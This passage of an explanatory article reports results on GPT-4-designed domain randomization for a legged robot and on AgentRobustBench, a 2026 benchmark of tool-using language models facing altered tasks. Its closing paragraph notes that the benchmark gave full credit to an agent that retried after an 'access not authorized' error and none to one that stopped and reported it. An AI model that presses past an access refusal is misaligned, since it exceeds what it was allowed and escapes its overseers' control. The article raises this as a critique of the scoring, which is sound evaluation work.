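| None | 1.21 m/s |
| Set by engineers for an earlier project | 1.35 m/s |
| The full measured limits | 1.43 m/s |
| Random ranges within the limits | 0.98 m/s |
| GPT-4's ranges within the limits, average of 16 | 1.66 m/s |
| GPT-4's ranges within the limits, best of 16 | 1.83 m/s |
| GPT-4's ranges without the limits | 0.09 m/s |

With the safety terms, the robot went from falling at the start to running at 1.21 m/s, and good randomization ranges added about 0.45 m/s on average. The team found the fastest set of ranges by trying all 16 on the robot. They note that simulated scores can't be used to choose between sets, because each policy trains on its own distribution. The full limits allowed friction coefficients from 0 to 10, and policies trained on them used more force than necessary on the real robot. In the paper's printed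 example, GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5.

The team also used the method for a new task, balancing the robot on a yoga ball. The simulator could only model the ball as solid and rigid, but the real one was hollow and soft. The team warned GPT-4 about this, and it varied the ball's bounciness, weight and friction. The robot stayed on the real ball for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, with a person holding a horizontal tether, and for 11 seconds in the simulator, with random disturbances. Here randomization did make up for a simulator error. The reward again penalized jerky and large movements, because the instructions had asked GPT-4 to protect the motors.

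### Randomized training for agents that use software tools

Researchers have also applied domain randomization to language models that call other software, such as a search service or a database. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between clean test tasks and real software as a reality gap. They altered 199 tasks with known correct answers in 22 ways, most of which they traced to faults that users had reported in real systems, and measured how much accuracy fell in 21 models.

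The team also used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 4,000 altered examples, and compared it with the same model trained on clean examples. Both solved about 64% of the clean tasks. The table shows how many percentage points lower each scored on the altered tasks.

| Alteration | Loss after clean training | Loss after randomized training | In the randomized training? |
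|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and rewordings | 2.0 | 0.9 | yes |
| Extra tools with the same name or a similar function | 14.3 | 14.7 | yes |
| Misleading names and descriptions of tools | 45.0 | 33.1 | yes |
| Error message after the first call | 31.5 | 23.1 | no |

Randomized training made the model clearly better at handling misleading descriptions and error messages. Typing errors had barely hurt the model even before this training, and the extra tools remained as harmful as before. The gain on error messages is the most surprising, because none of the training examples contained one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gain to the model's persistence. Among failures after an error message, the share where the model gave up without making another call fell from 47% to 34%. Total failures fell from 808 to 702, although wrong second calls rose.

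The benchmark's "Reward" category refers to misleading text about a tool's cost or speed. The training reward always scored whether the model chose the right tool and filled in the right values, so the study did not vary the goal or test for a misspecified reward.

The misleading names come close to a distinguishing environment. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested that it was cheap or fast, even when its description gave a higher cost. A model can succeed by relying on names alone as long as names and descriptions agree, but in the altered tasks they disagree. Training on the other alterations raised accuracy on these tasks from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3%. As with the coin, varying the property that separated the shortcut from the intended rule helped. But the test concerned how a model picks a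 tool for a given request, not whether it pursues what the user wants.

The scoring of responses to error messages leaves that question open. A model earned full credit if it tried again with the correct call and none if it stopped, even when the error was that access was not authorized. Most users would want another attempt after a timeout, but after a refusal of access a user might prefer the agent to stop and report the problem, which would score zero.
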